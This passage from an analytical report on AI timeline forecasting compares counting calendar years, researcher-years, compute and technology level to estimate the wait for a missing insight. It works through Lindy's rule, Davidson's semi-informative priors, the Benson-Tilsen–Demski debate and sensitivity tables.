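If compute can easily substitute for researchers, research effort follows compute, so measuring the wait in compute is nearly right. If it substitutes poorly, nearly all the extra compute is wasted because there aren't enough people to use it. Even unlimited compute would then raise research effort only to 4 times its starting level, so a forecaster would do better to count researchers.

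The answer for the middle case also depends on the weights. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which applies the middle case to technology in general, gives thinking work a weight of about 0.7, the share of US research spending that goes to labour. With that weight on staff, research effort in the example would rise 6.5-fold.

The claim that researchers can't do without experiments is therefore not enough to justify measuring the wait in compute. If researchers and compute are complements, compute sets the pace only when it is the scarcer of the two. It could be scarce despite its rapid growth, because experiments are getting bigger. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the total stock of AI chips, against four- to fivefold for training runs. If both rates held and the share of chips used for research stayed the same, the number of full-size experiments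 that laboratories could run would shrink by roughly a fifth to a third every year.

### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They have 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute must substitute easily for labor. The simple version of the calculation gives a σ of 2.58, which means easy substitution.

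They then replace compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by the compute the company used to train its models. This version allows for the possibility that an experiment of a fixed size teaches researchers less as the best models grow. The estimate drops to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that people can't replace experiments at all.

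The 2.58 estimate is sensitive to the method and data used. Calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89, which implies complements rather than substitutes. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives 1.49. The estimates based on near-frontier experiments stay between −0.77 and 0.13 in every check.

That consistency comes partly from how the data were constructed. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the true fraction was constant, a wrong value would not affect the estimates, but if it changed over time, both estimates would be distorted. As they acknowledge, the fixed fraction also makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, so the data can't show what happened when a laboratory ran more of them. The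 estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments implies a ratio of nine to one for the same year, rather than one to three, although the two figures may not cover the same things.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Until someone does this, σ could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to above two. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experimental compute out of its model but warns that such compute could be a strong complement to researchers.

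### Testing ideas in small runs

The main objection to measuring the wait in compute is that researchers can test an idea on a small model first. Whitfill and Wu allow for this with a multiplier. If a run a thousandth of full size is informative enough, the same compute allows a thousand times as many experiments. But a fixed multiplier helps only once, because a test that must be a thousandth the size of the largest model needs more compute as that model grows. Small runs free researchers from needing ever more compute only if people get better at drawing conclusions from them, or if a test of some fixed size is always enough.

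In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to investigate how much small runs reveal. They removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the transformer itself, made a small model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design that the transformer replaced. Ho and colleagues (2024) had estimated that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

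Most of the difference seems to come from scale. When Gundlach and colleagues set a harder performance target, which takes more compute to reach, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. Extended to 2023 training budgets, their curves imply a 352-fold gain from switching to the early transformer. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data gave another 3.7-fold gain. Together the two changes make up 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is very long, since the largest model they trained had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and they warn that the LSTM might have done better with more careful tuning. When they vary the difference between the two curves by 25%, the two changes still account for most of the gains.

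These results support part of the objection. The transformer already beat the LSTM in small tests, and Gundlach and colleagues note that the papers that first explored many of these improvements used models not much larger than their own. A small team could plausibly find the missing insight on modest hardware, but it would have trouble recognising the insight's importance, because at that scale a breakthrough can look like one more useful adjustment.

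Small runs can also give misleading results. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data. They got the balance wrong, partly because their models were too small, and a better rule came only in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that some methods may do worse than existing ones in small models but better in large ones. They don't give an example, but a researcher who tested only small models would discard such a method. If the missing insight is such a method, the wait for it depends on how many large experiments companies can afford and whether they are willing to run one on an idea that has failed every small test.

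Their results also complicate any forecast that expects the insight once the technology level, A, passes some threshold. If developers keep using a current type of transformer and only increase its compute, its algorithms appear to improve by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. A can therefore rise for years because budgets are growing, without anybody having a new idea.

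## The case that no measured input can time an unknown insight

Headcount can also rise for years without anybody having a new idea. If most new researchers refine language models, a forecaster can learn little from headcount about how many people are looking for a different approach. Some sceptics therefore doubt that any measurable input can predict when the search will succeed.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), argues that no measured input can predict when an unknown insight will arrive. The piece is a written debate with Abram Demski, an AI researcher who expects human-level AI much sooner. As far as Benson-Tilsen knows, the leading companies aren't working on the ideas that matter. "If you work on not-the-thing 3x faster, so what?" he asks. He puts the chance that their current work leads to AGI by 2030 below 4%.

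### What he thinks is missing

Benson-Tilsen thinks general intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas, and he sees no strong evidence that researchers already have most of them. He thinks language models lack the ability to form concepts on their own. A child works out what a chair is largely alone and later attaches the word to the concept, while a language model gets its concepts mostly from what people have written. He also points out that the models need far more data than a person does, and that a person who knew everything the models know could do much more with it.

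He doesn't expect current research to produce these ideas, because of the kind of feedback it relies on. Evolution selected among whole organisms, so it could favour a genetic change whose benefit appeared only after twenty years of growing up. AI researchers get most of their feedback from short tasks with checkable answers and from small training runs that they use to plan the large ones. On this view, extra compute mostly provides more feedback of the same kind. Text doesn't make up for this either, since people rarely write down the false starts that led to a discovery.

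He also doubts that ideas of this size come faster when researchers have more time. He says most people never have one, and the lucky have one in a lifetime, after a long struggle. He accepts that AI tools could speed up the search, but thinks they are unlikely to make it much more than twice as fast.

Demski replies that fields differ in how much they depend on rare, large insights. A programmer can often make an algorithm ten times faster by finding several small improvements. He thinks AI research is closer to this kind of work, because researchers can quickly test whether a change works. Neither can settle the matter by pointing to past AI progress, since they disagree about whether the missing ideas resemble past ones.

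Benson-Tilsen concludes that people should be fairly uninformed about the date, and that an uninformed forecaster should spread the probability over a long period. But Lindy's rule, which is also meant for uninformed forecasters, gives short waits. In comments on his essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years. Lindy's rule gives odds that low only after a wait of 90 to about 500 years. Counting from the introduction of the transformer, the rule gave a 63% chance over ten years in 2023.

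His range is much closer to Davidson's calendar-year estimate, which counts years from 1956 and assumes a 1 in 300 chance in the first year. As of 2023, that gave about a 3% chance over the next ten years and 4% over the next fifteen. A forecast that leaves out researchers and compute therefore isn't neutral, because the forecaster still has to decide when the search began and how hard the problem looked at the start.

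### One missing idea or several

The number of missing ideas matters just as much. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy includes a calculation that assumes several independent requirements remain and that people have worked on each since 1956 without success. Following Laplace's rule, it gives each requirement a 50% chance of being met in the first year of work, which falls, after the failures since, to a 20% chance of being met between 2020 and 2036. If two remain, the chance that both are met in that period is 20% of 20%, or 4%.

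The last column of the table applies Lindy's rule to ideas that people have sought only since the transformer, again assuming that the ideas are independent and that people can work on all of them at once.

| Ideas still missing | Sought since 1956: chance of having all by 2036 | Sought since 1956: chance of having all by 2120 | Sought since 2017: median wait for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% | 9 years |
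| 2 | 4% | 37% | 22 years |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% | 35 years |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% | 61 years |

Davidson calls the assumption of independence aggressive. If a problem had a thousand parts and researchers had solved 997, the calculation would treat the last three as no easier than if nobody had solved any. But success with one idea is a reason to expect the others sooner, so the true waits should lie between the first row and the row for the actual number.

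Thane Ruthenis agrees with Benson-Tilsen that current methods won't reach AGI, but expects it much sooner. In *A Bear Case* (2025), he argues that larger models keep getting better at predicting text while their gains in general usefulness shrink, and that training by trial and error helps mainly where a computer can check the answer. He thinks the models are good at particular tasks close to their training data, and that people mistake this for general ability.

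He nevertheless believes that few insights remain, and he roughly guesses 5 to 15 years. He expects someone to find a different approach, probably in the 2030s. It could be a slight change to language models or something entirely new, and it could come from a large company or a start-up. He thinks the companies' forecasts have almost nothing to do with when this will happen. The companies will keep raising money for compute even if their bet on language models becomes less likely to succeed, because the bet can pay off only at enormous scale. If he is right, spending measures how committed the companies are to the current approach, and it could rise while the search for another one shrinks.

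Ruthenis wrote that if AI systems "solved" mathematics, the rest of his predictions might not hold. Beating a benchmark would not count as solving it, since he mostly expected AI systems to beat FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025 and still expected mathematics to stay unsolved. AI systems have improved a great deal since he wrote this in early 2025, which weakens his case that current methods are close to their limits. Benson-Tilsen's test is harder to meet, because he asks for AI systems that regularly invent concepts mathematicians find interesting, and a proof need not contain a new concept. A forecaster could not use either test to work out how long the wait will be if something is still missing.

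### How fast the chance should fall if growth doesn't deliver

At the start of the debate, Demski gave about a 50% chance that AI able to improve itself rapidly would arrive by 2029. If it hasn't arrived by about 2030, he expects the yearly chance to fall sharply, because companies can't keep multiplying their computing budgets for much longer.

Benson-Tilsen asks why the yearly chance should drop so sharply. If current systems lack something, the missing part could be a small adjustment, several adjustments or a large body of new ideas, and nobody has good grounds for ruling out the sizes in between. A forecaster who spreads the probability over all of them will lower the yearly chance a little with each year without success. A sudden drop makes sense only for someone who thinks current methods will either succeed by a particular date or fail altogether.

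Demski answers that the drop comes mainly from money running out. Whether that makes the drop sudden depends on which input is used to time the insight. If each doubling of compute has the same chance of producing the insight, as in Davidson's compute trials, the yearly chance is proportional to the number of doublings per year. If compute growth fell from two doublings a year to 0.4, the rate from cheaper hardware alone, the yearly chance would immediately fall to about a fifth of what it was.

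A clock based on researchers gives a smoother decline in the hazard rate. Suppose a field has grown steadily from 1,000 to 10,000 researchers in the nine years since its last breakthrough, about 35,000 researcher-years in total. Under Lindy's rule applied to researcher-years, the hazard rate is this year's effort divided by the total so far, or 28% a year. If hiring then stops, the rate falls slowly because the 10,000 people are still working, reaching 15% after three years and 7% after ten.

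If the field never stopped growing, the chance of success per year would settle at about 26%, however long the search failed. Davidson rejects this version of the researcher clock because it would give the same chance for the next year even after a million years of failure. He prefers to define a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years, which makes the chance per year decline slowly even in a growing field.

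The chance of finding the insight could decline over a few years for reasons unrelated to budgets. In the discussion under Benson-Tilsen's 2023 essay, Vladimir Nesov argued that large models had given researchers many new parts to experiment with, and that simple tinkering with them might be enough. As the promising experiments fail, the chance of success by tinkering goes down. This is a reason to think the chance is unusually high now and will fall gradually, since the experiments take time to try.

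Demski's own estimates also make a cliff less likely. He put the chance of superhuman AI by mid-2030 at no more than 10% if only the size of training runs changed, so most of his forecast depended on new methods. He counted two big changes in how companies trained language models between 2022 and 2024, and expected one or two more before AI systems sped up research considerably. A limit on budgets would leave fewer people and experiments for finding new methods, but it wouldn't stop the work at once. By the end of the debate he had lowered his forecast from 50% to about 30%.

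### Whether trials have to be real

Another objection concerns Davidson's trials. Human-level AI, if it comes, will come at the end of a long series of steps that build on each other, and nobody can say which piece of work was the first attempt at it. In 1957 the chance of success was practically zero, whatever researchers did. Davidson's method starts from a first-trial probability, the chance of success he assigns to the first trial before any failures. It is hard to say what that probability refers to if nobody can identify the trial, and wrong to assume that every later trial has the same chance of success.

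Davidson accepts that the picture is unrealistic, but he replies that a forecaster can start the count later, say in 1966, to leave out years when success was impossible. The forecaster can also require several tasks, done together or in order, which makes the early chances of success very low. After 20 to 50 years of research, the models with several tasks give results within a factor of two of the simple one, because they don't assume any particular share of the tasks is still undone.

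His third reply is that the trials are dispensable. What the method really provides is a probability distribution over the total input that AGI will take, whether the input is years, researcher-years or compute. In his preferred version, the chance that AGI arrives in the nth unit of input is approximately

P(n) ≈ β/(β + n)², where β = 1/(first-trial probability) − 1

β is also the median amount of input required. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, β is 299, and there is a 25% chance that 100 units are enough. Someone can hold this view without believing that any unit was an attempt.

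Davidson then checks how much the shape of the curve matters. With trials measured in calendar years and a first-trial probability of 1/300, his curve gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. The chance is 5.2% if the probability per year is known and never changes, and 5.3% if every year gets the same share of the probability from the outset. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the three results are 8.9%, 15% and 16%. He suspects that no reasonable curve with the same assumptions about difficulty, past failure and the growth of inputs would change his result by more than a factor of two, though he admits that the argument isn't conclusive.

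This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can identify the first trial. But Davidson acknowledges that without trials, nothing explains why the distribution should have this shape rather than another. It also doesn't answer Benson-Tilsen's complaint, because a distribution over total input is useful only if more of that input brings the insight closer. If 95% of researchers are doing something irrelevant, it isn't obvious why anyone should count them.

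### When irrelevant researchers cancel out

In fact the size of the irrelevant majority makes no difference as long as it stays in proportion. Let s be the share of research effort that goes into looking for new approaches. If the field has put in E researcher-years so far and will put in ΔE more, the relevant amounts are sE and sΔE. Lindy's rule then gives

P(still missing) = sE/(sE + sΔE) = E/(E + ΔE)

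and s disappears. A low share means a slow search in the future, but it also means that the past failure is weaker evidence that the insight is hard to find. The two effects are equal and opposite. They cancel in Jones's equation too, where a constant share only changes the constant δ.

In the field that grew from 1,000 to 10,000 researchers, a 50% chance of the insight requires another 35,000 researcher-years. If growth continues, that takes two and a half years. The estimate is the same whether 10% or 1% of the field is looking for the insight.

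The result changes if the share of researchers searching for a new approach falls. Suppose that 100 of the original 1,000 researchers were searching, and that everyone who joined later went into refinement, so the share fell from 10% to 1%. The searchers have put in 900 researcher-years in nine years, and they need another nine to double that. The forecast based on total headcount is too short by more than six years, and the forecast based on calendar years is exactly right.

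The time to another 900 researcher-years of searching depends on how many of the 10,000 go on to search, as the table shows.

| People searching from now on | Share of the field | Even chance within |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 18 years |
| 100 | 1% | 9 years |
| 200 | 2% | 4.5 years |
| 1,000 | 10% | 11 months |

The total headcount is the same in every row. The last row is roughly the future Alexander expects, in which companies turn to new ideas once scaling stalls. Even if that happens, the row is too optimistic, because it ignores duplicated work and steps that have to happen in order. The first two rows are closer to Ruthenis's picture, in which companies stay committed to scaling.

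To use this argument, a sceptic has to show that the share is falling. The share is very hard to measure because researchers often can't tell in advance whether a project is refinement or a new approach. The transformer, for example, came out of work on machine translation. Even if we knew the number of searchers, some of the refinement would speed up their work. Demski thinks AI research has long had more ideas than people could turn into working systems, and gives the example of a professor's design that takes generations of students thirty years to build. If better programming tools halved that work, the 100 searchers would need four and a half years instead of nine.

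The history of mathematics gives the sceptics a little support. Kang and colleagues found no significant change in the time from conjecture to proof as the field grew, as one would expect if newcomers took up new problems instead of joining work on old ones. But AI companies can move people between projects much more deliberately than mathematicians do, and would have strong reasons to if their current methods stopped improving.

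A forecaster can also correct for the relevance objection by counting only the effort spent looking for new approaches. If total research effort grows by 20% a year and the share looking for new approaches falls by 5% a year, the relevant effort grows by 14% a year, since 1.20 × 0.95 = 1.14. If the share falls by about 17% a year, the relevant effort doesn't grow, and the forecaster should go back to counting years.

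## How much growth in research effort shortens the wait: a worked calculation

Growth in the research effort a forecaster counts can shorten the expected wait for the insight a great deal or not at all. The effect depends on whether the chance of producing the insight is constant per researcher-year, per fixed amount of technological progress, or per fixed percentage rise in total effort.

The example in this section assumes that the missing insight is about as large as the transformer, which appeared nine years ago, and that research effort has grown at a continuous rate g since 2017 and will keep growing at that rate. At a continuous rate of 20%, effort rises by 22% a year, since e^0.2 = 1.22. The duplication exponent λ is 1 unless the text gives another value. Nobody knows the chance of finding the insight, so the forecaster applies Lindy's rule to whichever input they are counting.

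The waits below were calculated for this report, except where the text credits a source. The decimals make the cases easier to compare, but nobody can forecast a discovery to the nearest month.

### An equal chance per researcher-year

Set yearly effort in 2017 to 1. It is now e^(9g), and the total since 2017 is (e^(9g) − 1)/g. In T years the total will be (e^(g(9+T)) − 1)/g. The median wait is the time at which the total has doubled:

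e^(g(9+T)) − 1 = 2 · (e^(9g) − 1)

Solving for T gives

T = ln(2 − e^(−9g)) / g

Suppose the field had 1,000 researchers in 2017 and has grown at 20% a year. It now has about 6,050 researchers and has put in about 25,200 researcher-years since 2017. At its present size, it would need 4.2 years to put in that many again. If it keeps growing at 20% a year, it would need 3.0 years.

The same equation gives a 25% chance of success when the total has grown by a third, and a 75% chance when it has quadrupled.

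| Growth in effort (continuous) | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| 10% | 1.8 years | 4.7 years | 10.2 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 3.0 years | 6.3 years |
| 30% | 0.9 years | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 0.6 years | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |

The first ten points of growth nearly halve the median wait, while going from 30% to 50% saves less than a year. Growth shortens the long waits most. At 20%, the 25% point falls from three years to 1.2, and the 75% point falls from 27 years to 6.3. The chance of waiting more than 20 years is 31% if Lindy's rule applies to calendar years and 1.5% if it applies to research effort growing 20% a year. A forecaster who accepts the second assumption almost rules out a long wait, which is a much stronger claim than expecting a short one.

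The difficulty exponent β doesn't enter the calculation, so someone who believes AI progress gets harder very quickly could still get a median of three years, as long as that increasing difficulty doesn't apply to the insight itself. Duplication does affect the result, because useful effort grows at λ · g. At 20% growth, halving λ has the same effect as halving the growth rate, and the median goes from 3.0 years back to 4.7.

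Growth also weakens two of the arguments for a long wait. The first is that each advance as large as the transformer may have only an even chance of being the missing one. That doubles the calendar median from nine years to eighteen, but at 20% growth the median rises only from 3.0 years to 4.9, because the extra researcher-years arrive quickly. The second is that several ideas may be missing. If people can search for all of them at once and the ideas are independent, the median wait at 20% growth is 5.5 years for two ideas and 9.4 for five, compared with calendar medians of 22 and 61. Anyone who expects a wait of decades because several ideas are missing also has to reject the assumption that every researcher-year has an equal chance of success, or expect growth to end.

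The growth rate depends on which inputs count as effort. Cunningham and colleagues express the growth of research effort as the average growth rate of human labour, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that help with research, weighted by what laboratories spend on each. Suppose a laboratory spends a third of its budget on staff, which grows at 20% a year, and the rest on compute, which grows at 60%. Effort then grows at about 47%, and the median wait is 1.5 years instead of 3.0. The weighting assumes that spending shares reflect how much each input contributes, which may not be true when one input is a bottleneck.

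### Why the start date hardly matters

If research effort grows at 20% a year, counting it from the start of modern deep learning in 2010 gives a median wait of 3.4 years, and counting from 1956 gives 3.5. Lindy's rule in calendar years gives 16 and 70 years for the same start dates. After a long period of 20% growth, half of the total effort comes from the last ln 2/0.2 = 3.5 years, and the researchers of the 1960s and 1970s were too few to add much.

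The figure for 1956 is based on 20% growth for 70 years, which would have turned ten researchers into twelve million. Effort must have grown more slowly for most of that time. If it grew at 10% until 2017 and at 20% since, the median wait counted from 1956 is 3.9 years, so the result still holds with more realistic growth.

The start date stands for the size of the missing insight. Someone who thinks AI needs an insight as large as the transformer counts from 2017, and someone who thinks it needs to start again from something other than neural networks should count from the 1950s. Under this assumption, both predict nearly the same date for the insight. That would make sense if early researchers were no more likely than recent ones to have a large idea, and were too few to have had many. It makes less sense if the largest ideas need long periods of work that nobody can hurry, or if early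 researchers were unusually productive.

The multi-layer perceptron provides one test of the assumption that every researcher-year has the same chance of producing the missing insight. In 1976 it was nine years old, and modern deep learning was still 34 years away. The newer copy of Davidson's 2021 report, Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, lists OECD figures in which AI publications rose by 9% a year from 1980 to 2019. If effort grew at that rate from 1967 onwards, a forecaster in 1976 who made this assumption would have put the probability of waiting another 34 years or more at about 3%. A forecaster who counted calendar years instead would have said 21%. The long wait is some evidence against the assumption, but one case can't refute it, particularly since slow computers caused part of the delay.

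### An equal chance per unit of technology

If the insight comes within reach as the field advances, the forecaster can assume that each one-unit increase in the technology level A has the same unknown chance of producing it. For example, if A is the efficiency of algorithms relative to 2017, an increase from 1 to 2 is as likely to produce the insight as an increase from 10 to 11.

In steady growth A grows at r · g, so the calculation is the same as before with r · g in place of g:

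T = ln(2 − e^(−9 · r · g)) / (r · g)

If the count goes back so far that the starting level hardly matters, this becomes

T = ln 2 / (r · g)

The table gives the median wait at 20% growth.

| Returns to research (r) | Count from the transformer | Count after long growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 5.6 years | 10.4 years |
| 1 | 3.0 years | 3.5 years |
| 3 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |

The row for r = 1 matches the researcher-year result because, with λ and β both equal to 1, each researcher-year adds the same amount to A. Davidson mentions this way of deriving the plain researcher-year count, though the match is exact only at these values.

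The start date matters again when r is low. At r = 1/3 the technology level grows by less than 7% a year, so it takes about ten years to double, and much of what researchers have achieved dates from before 2017. The returns to research also matter far more than any plausible error in the growth rate. The wait after long growth is eight months if r is 5, as it is for computer chips in the data of Bloom and colleagues, but nearly twelve years if r is 0.3, as it is for the US economy.

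Low returns fit the one long wait on record a little better. With r = 1/3 and the same 9% growth, the 1976 forecaster would have put the chance of waiting another 34 years at 12%.

The result depends on the scale used to measure technology. The square root of algorithmic efficiency grows half as fast as efficiency itself, so using it halves r, and after long growth the wait doubles from 3.5 years to 7. Neither scale is wrong, and the growth equation gives no reason to prefer either as a measure of how close the field is to an undiscovered idea. Davidson also objects that if each unit increase in A has an equal chance of bringing success, each successive 1% rise is more likely than the last to bring it, and he doesn't have the impression that impressive breakthroughs become more frequent in this way.

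The formula also requires growth to have been steady. In the notation used here, the equation that Cunningham and colleagues give for other times is

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ · g − β · g_A

where g_A is the growth rate of technology. Suppose λ = 1 and β = 3, and effort grew at 10% for decades, so that technology grew at 3.3%. If growth in effort now doubles to 20%, technology growth eventually doubles as well, to 6.7%. But after five years it has reached only 4.9%, and after ten years 5.9%. A forecaster who puts the new growth rate straight into the formula will get too short a wait.

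### An equal chance per percentage rise in effort

Davidson derives his preferred trial, a 1% rise in total researcher-years (E), from the claims that β is greater than zero and that each 1% rise in the technology level (A) has the same chance of producing human-level AI. Since A is proportional to E^(1/β), a 1% rise in E always raises A by the same percentage. With β = 0.5, for example, it raises A by 2.01%, the same as two successive 1% rises.

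If the field with 1,000 researchers in 2017 had always grown at 20% a year, its researchers had put in 5,000 researcher-years by then and have put in about 30,200 by now, six times as many. Lindy's rule gives an even chance that the total will rise sixfold again, to about 183,000, before the insight arrives. At 20% growth this takes nine years. At 10% growth the total has risen only 2.5-fold since 2017, and the next 2.5-fold rise also takes nine years. So at any steady growth rate, counting researcher-years gives the same wait as applying Lindy's rule to calendar years.

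λ and β drop out for the same reason. A lower λ makes cumulative effort grow more slowly, but it did so in the past nine years as well. A higher β means that each 1% of effort buys less progress, but the unknown chance per 1% of effort already reflects this, because the forecaster infers it from the same field's record.

Only a change in the growth rate moves the forecast, and then the wait is roughly

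T = 9 · (past growth rate of the total) / (future growth rate of the total)

If the total began to grow twice as fast, the median wait would fall from nine years to four and a half. But a jump in hiring doesn't double the total's growth rate at once, because the total includes decades of earlier work. If growth in the number of researchers doubles today from 20% to 40%, the median falls to 6.0 years, and if it doubles from 10% to 20%, only to 6.8 years. Halving λ slows the response just as halving both growth rates does, so λ drops out of the calculation only while growth is steady.

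Davidson points out that the count can't start from zero, because the first researcher-year would then be an infinite percentage rise. The forecaster has to include effort from before the start date and decide how much of it was relevant. Suppose only a tenth of the 5,000 researcher-years before 2017 were relevant to the missing insight. The total has then risen about 51-fold in nine years, mostly at the beginning, when it was small. Another 51-fold rise at 20% growth takes 19 years. The median has more than doubled because of an input that hardly anyone could estimate. That input doesn't affect the count of researcher-years since the transformer.

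λ and β matter again when a forecaster takes the chance of success from other fields. Davidson does this. He sets the chance so that an AI field growing at 4.3% a year, the US average for all research, gives the same forecast as counting calendar years with a first-trial probability of 1/300. If AI grows faster, more trials occur each year.

| Growth of AI researcher-years | Chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020 |
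|---|---|
| 3% | 3.2% |
| 4.3% | 4.2% |
| 7% | 6.0% |
| 11% | 7.9% |
| 16% | 9.7% |
| 21% | 11% |

These are Davidson's figures. Growth of 21% is almost five times as fast as growth of 4.3%, but the chance is less than three times as high, because a faster-growing field has also failed more often since 1956. The chance can't rise above 20% however fast the field grows, because that is what Lindy's rule gives after 64 years of waiting.

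The growth rate of the comparison field matters almost as much as AI's own. If Davidson replaces his normal growth rate of 4.3% with 8.6%, about the highest he found for individual fields, the chance with 11% growth in AI research effort falls from 7.9% to 5.1%. He also assumes that 1% more effort advances AI as much as it advances a typical field. If it advanced AI twice as much, the chance with 11% growth would be about 11%.

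Davidson also considers a field that grew more slowly in the past and concludes that the results wouldn't change much. If the total had grown at 4.3% until 2020 and at 11% afterwards, the chance would be about 10% instead of 8%. The effect is small because his low estimate comes mostly from the first-trial probability, which is the same in both cases. In the transformer example, the only evidence against a quick discovery is the nine years of failure, so a change in growth has more effect.

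Davidson's report includes one more version, in which a year's trials are proportional to the logarithm of the number of people working that year. It allows for duplication among researchers working at the same time, but not for ideas getting harder to find from year to year. With 10,000 researchers in 2017 and growth of 20%, it gives a median wait of 7.7 years. This is close to the calendar answer because the logarithm of a large headcount changes slowly.

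### If growth stops

All the waits so far assume that growth continues. Suppose instead that effort has grown at 20% a year for a long time and then stays at today's level. Total effort so far is five times today's yearly effort, so with an equal chance per researcher-year, doubling the total takes 5 years and doubling it again takes 10 more. If the count begins with the transformer, the doublings take 4.2 and 8.3 years.

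A field that stops growing after a long period of growth at g needs 1/g years to double its total research effort, while one that keeps growing needs ln 2/g. The median wait is therefore 44% longer if growth stops, whatever the earlier rate. Later percentiles increase by more. After long growth at 20%, stopping moves the 75% point from 6.9 years to 15 and the 90% point from 11.5 years to 45. Someone who expects budgets to level off soon can keep roughly the same median but should allow for a much longer wait.

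If research effort declined, the insight might never arrive. If effort shrank at 20% a year, as fast as it had grown, all future work would add up to five years at today's level, the same as the total so far. The chance of ever finding the insight would then be 50%. If effort shrank at 10% a year, the chance would be 67%.

If the chance depends on the technology level, the effect of halting growth depends on λ and β individually, not only on their ratio r. Suppose r = 1/3 and research staff has long grown 20% a year, which gives a median wait of 10.4 years if growth continues. With λ = 1 and β = 3, the median wait without growth is 35 years, because doubling the technology level requires cumulative effort to reach eight times its current total. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1.5, r is the same but the wait is 18 years. A lower λ means more duplication, so past growth in staff added less useful effort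 than it seemed to, and the field loses less when growth ends.

If staff numbers stop growing, the waits are longest when every equal percentage rise in total research effort has the same chance of producing the insight. The total still has to rise sixfold to reach the median, which takes a constant staff 25 years instead of nine. The 25% point moves only from 3 years to 4.1, but the 75% point moves from 27 years to about 1,100, because each year of work by a constant staff adds a smaller percentage to the total than the year before.

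Davidson made a projection of this kind for AGI. He assumed that the number of AI researchers would grow until 2100, about 150 years after the field began, and then stay constant. He reasoned that it can't keep growing at 11%, and he expected it to level off by about the time the world's population does. The table gives the probability, as seen from 1956, that AGI takes longer than a given number of years. The calendar column comes from his version with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one trial a year.

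| Years of effort | Calendar years | Growth of 4.3% until 2100 | Growth of 12.9% until 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 67% | 67% | 40% |
| 300 | 50% | 60% | 35% |
| 1,200 | 20% | 56% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 51% | 32% |

With growth of 4.3%, only about a tenth of the probability remaining at the halt falls in the next 150 years, compared with a quarter when each calendar year counts equally. Faster growth shifts more of the probability to before 2100 but leaves the curve almost as flat afterwards. Davidson regards the long tail as an advantage because he doesn't want to rule out that AGI is extraordinarily hard.

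Davidson acknowledges that the 12.9% column is an illustration. He cites a 2019 count of 22,400 published AI researchers, which would grow to more than 400 million by 2100 at 12.9% a year. If growth has to end well before then, very long waits are more likely than the column shows.

### Dividing the probability between assumptions

A forecaster who can't choose between these assumptions can give each some weight, but should adjust the weights over time. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson argues that each year without success should shift weight towards the assumptions that made early success less likely. In his example, counting calendar years and counting percentage rises in researcher-years get equal weight in 1956, with growth of 21%. By 2020 the weight on researcher-years has fallen to 38%, because that assumption made early success more likely.

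The same can happen with the transformer example. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two assumptions: an equal chance per researcher-year, with a median of 3.0 years at 20% growth, and an equal chance per percentage rise, with a median of nine. The combined median is 4.7 years, below the midpoint of six, because the researcher-year assumption makes the insight so likely in the next few years. The chance that the insight is still missing after six more years is 26% under the researcher-year assumption and 60% under the percentage assumption. If that happens, the forecaster should lower the weight on researcher-years from 50% to 31%. Six years of continued growth without the insight would therefore be evidence about which assumption is right as well as about how difficult the insight is.

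The table below gives the median wait in years as one input changes at a time. The baseline has 20% growth before and after 2017, λ = 1, and a count that begins with the transformer. The technology column uses β = 3, so r is 1/3.

| Change to the example | Equal chance per researcher-year | Equal chance per unit of technology | Equal chance per percentage rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 5.6 | 9 |
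| Growth of 10% throughout | 4.7 | 6.9 | 9 |
| λ halved | 4.7 | 6.9 | 9 |
| β halved | 3.0 | 4.0 | 9 |
| Count from 2010 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 16 |
| Count from 1956 | 3.5 | 10.3 | 70 |
| Growth doubles to 40% now | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| Growth stops now | 4.2 | 10.3 | 25 |

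## Estimates of diminishing returns in AI research

If the missing insight comes within reach as AI technology advances, the wait for it depends heavily on r, the returns to research. Estimates of r from Bloom and colleagues' data are 0.3 for the US economy and 5 for computer chips. Most estimates for AI software fall between 0.8 and 1.6, so 1% more cumulative research input raises algorithmic efficiency by roughly 1%. The evidence is thin, and reasonable choices of data can move the estimate from 0.4 to above 3. Forecasters need separate values of λ and β to work out what happens if growth in research effort suddenly stops or speeds up, but nobody has precise estimates of each for machine learning.

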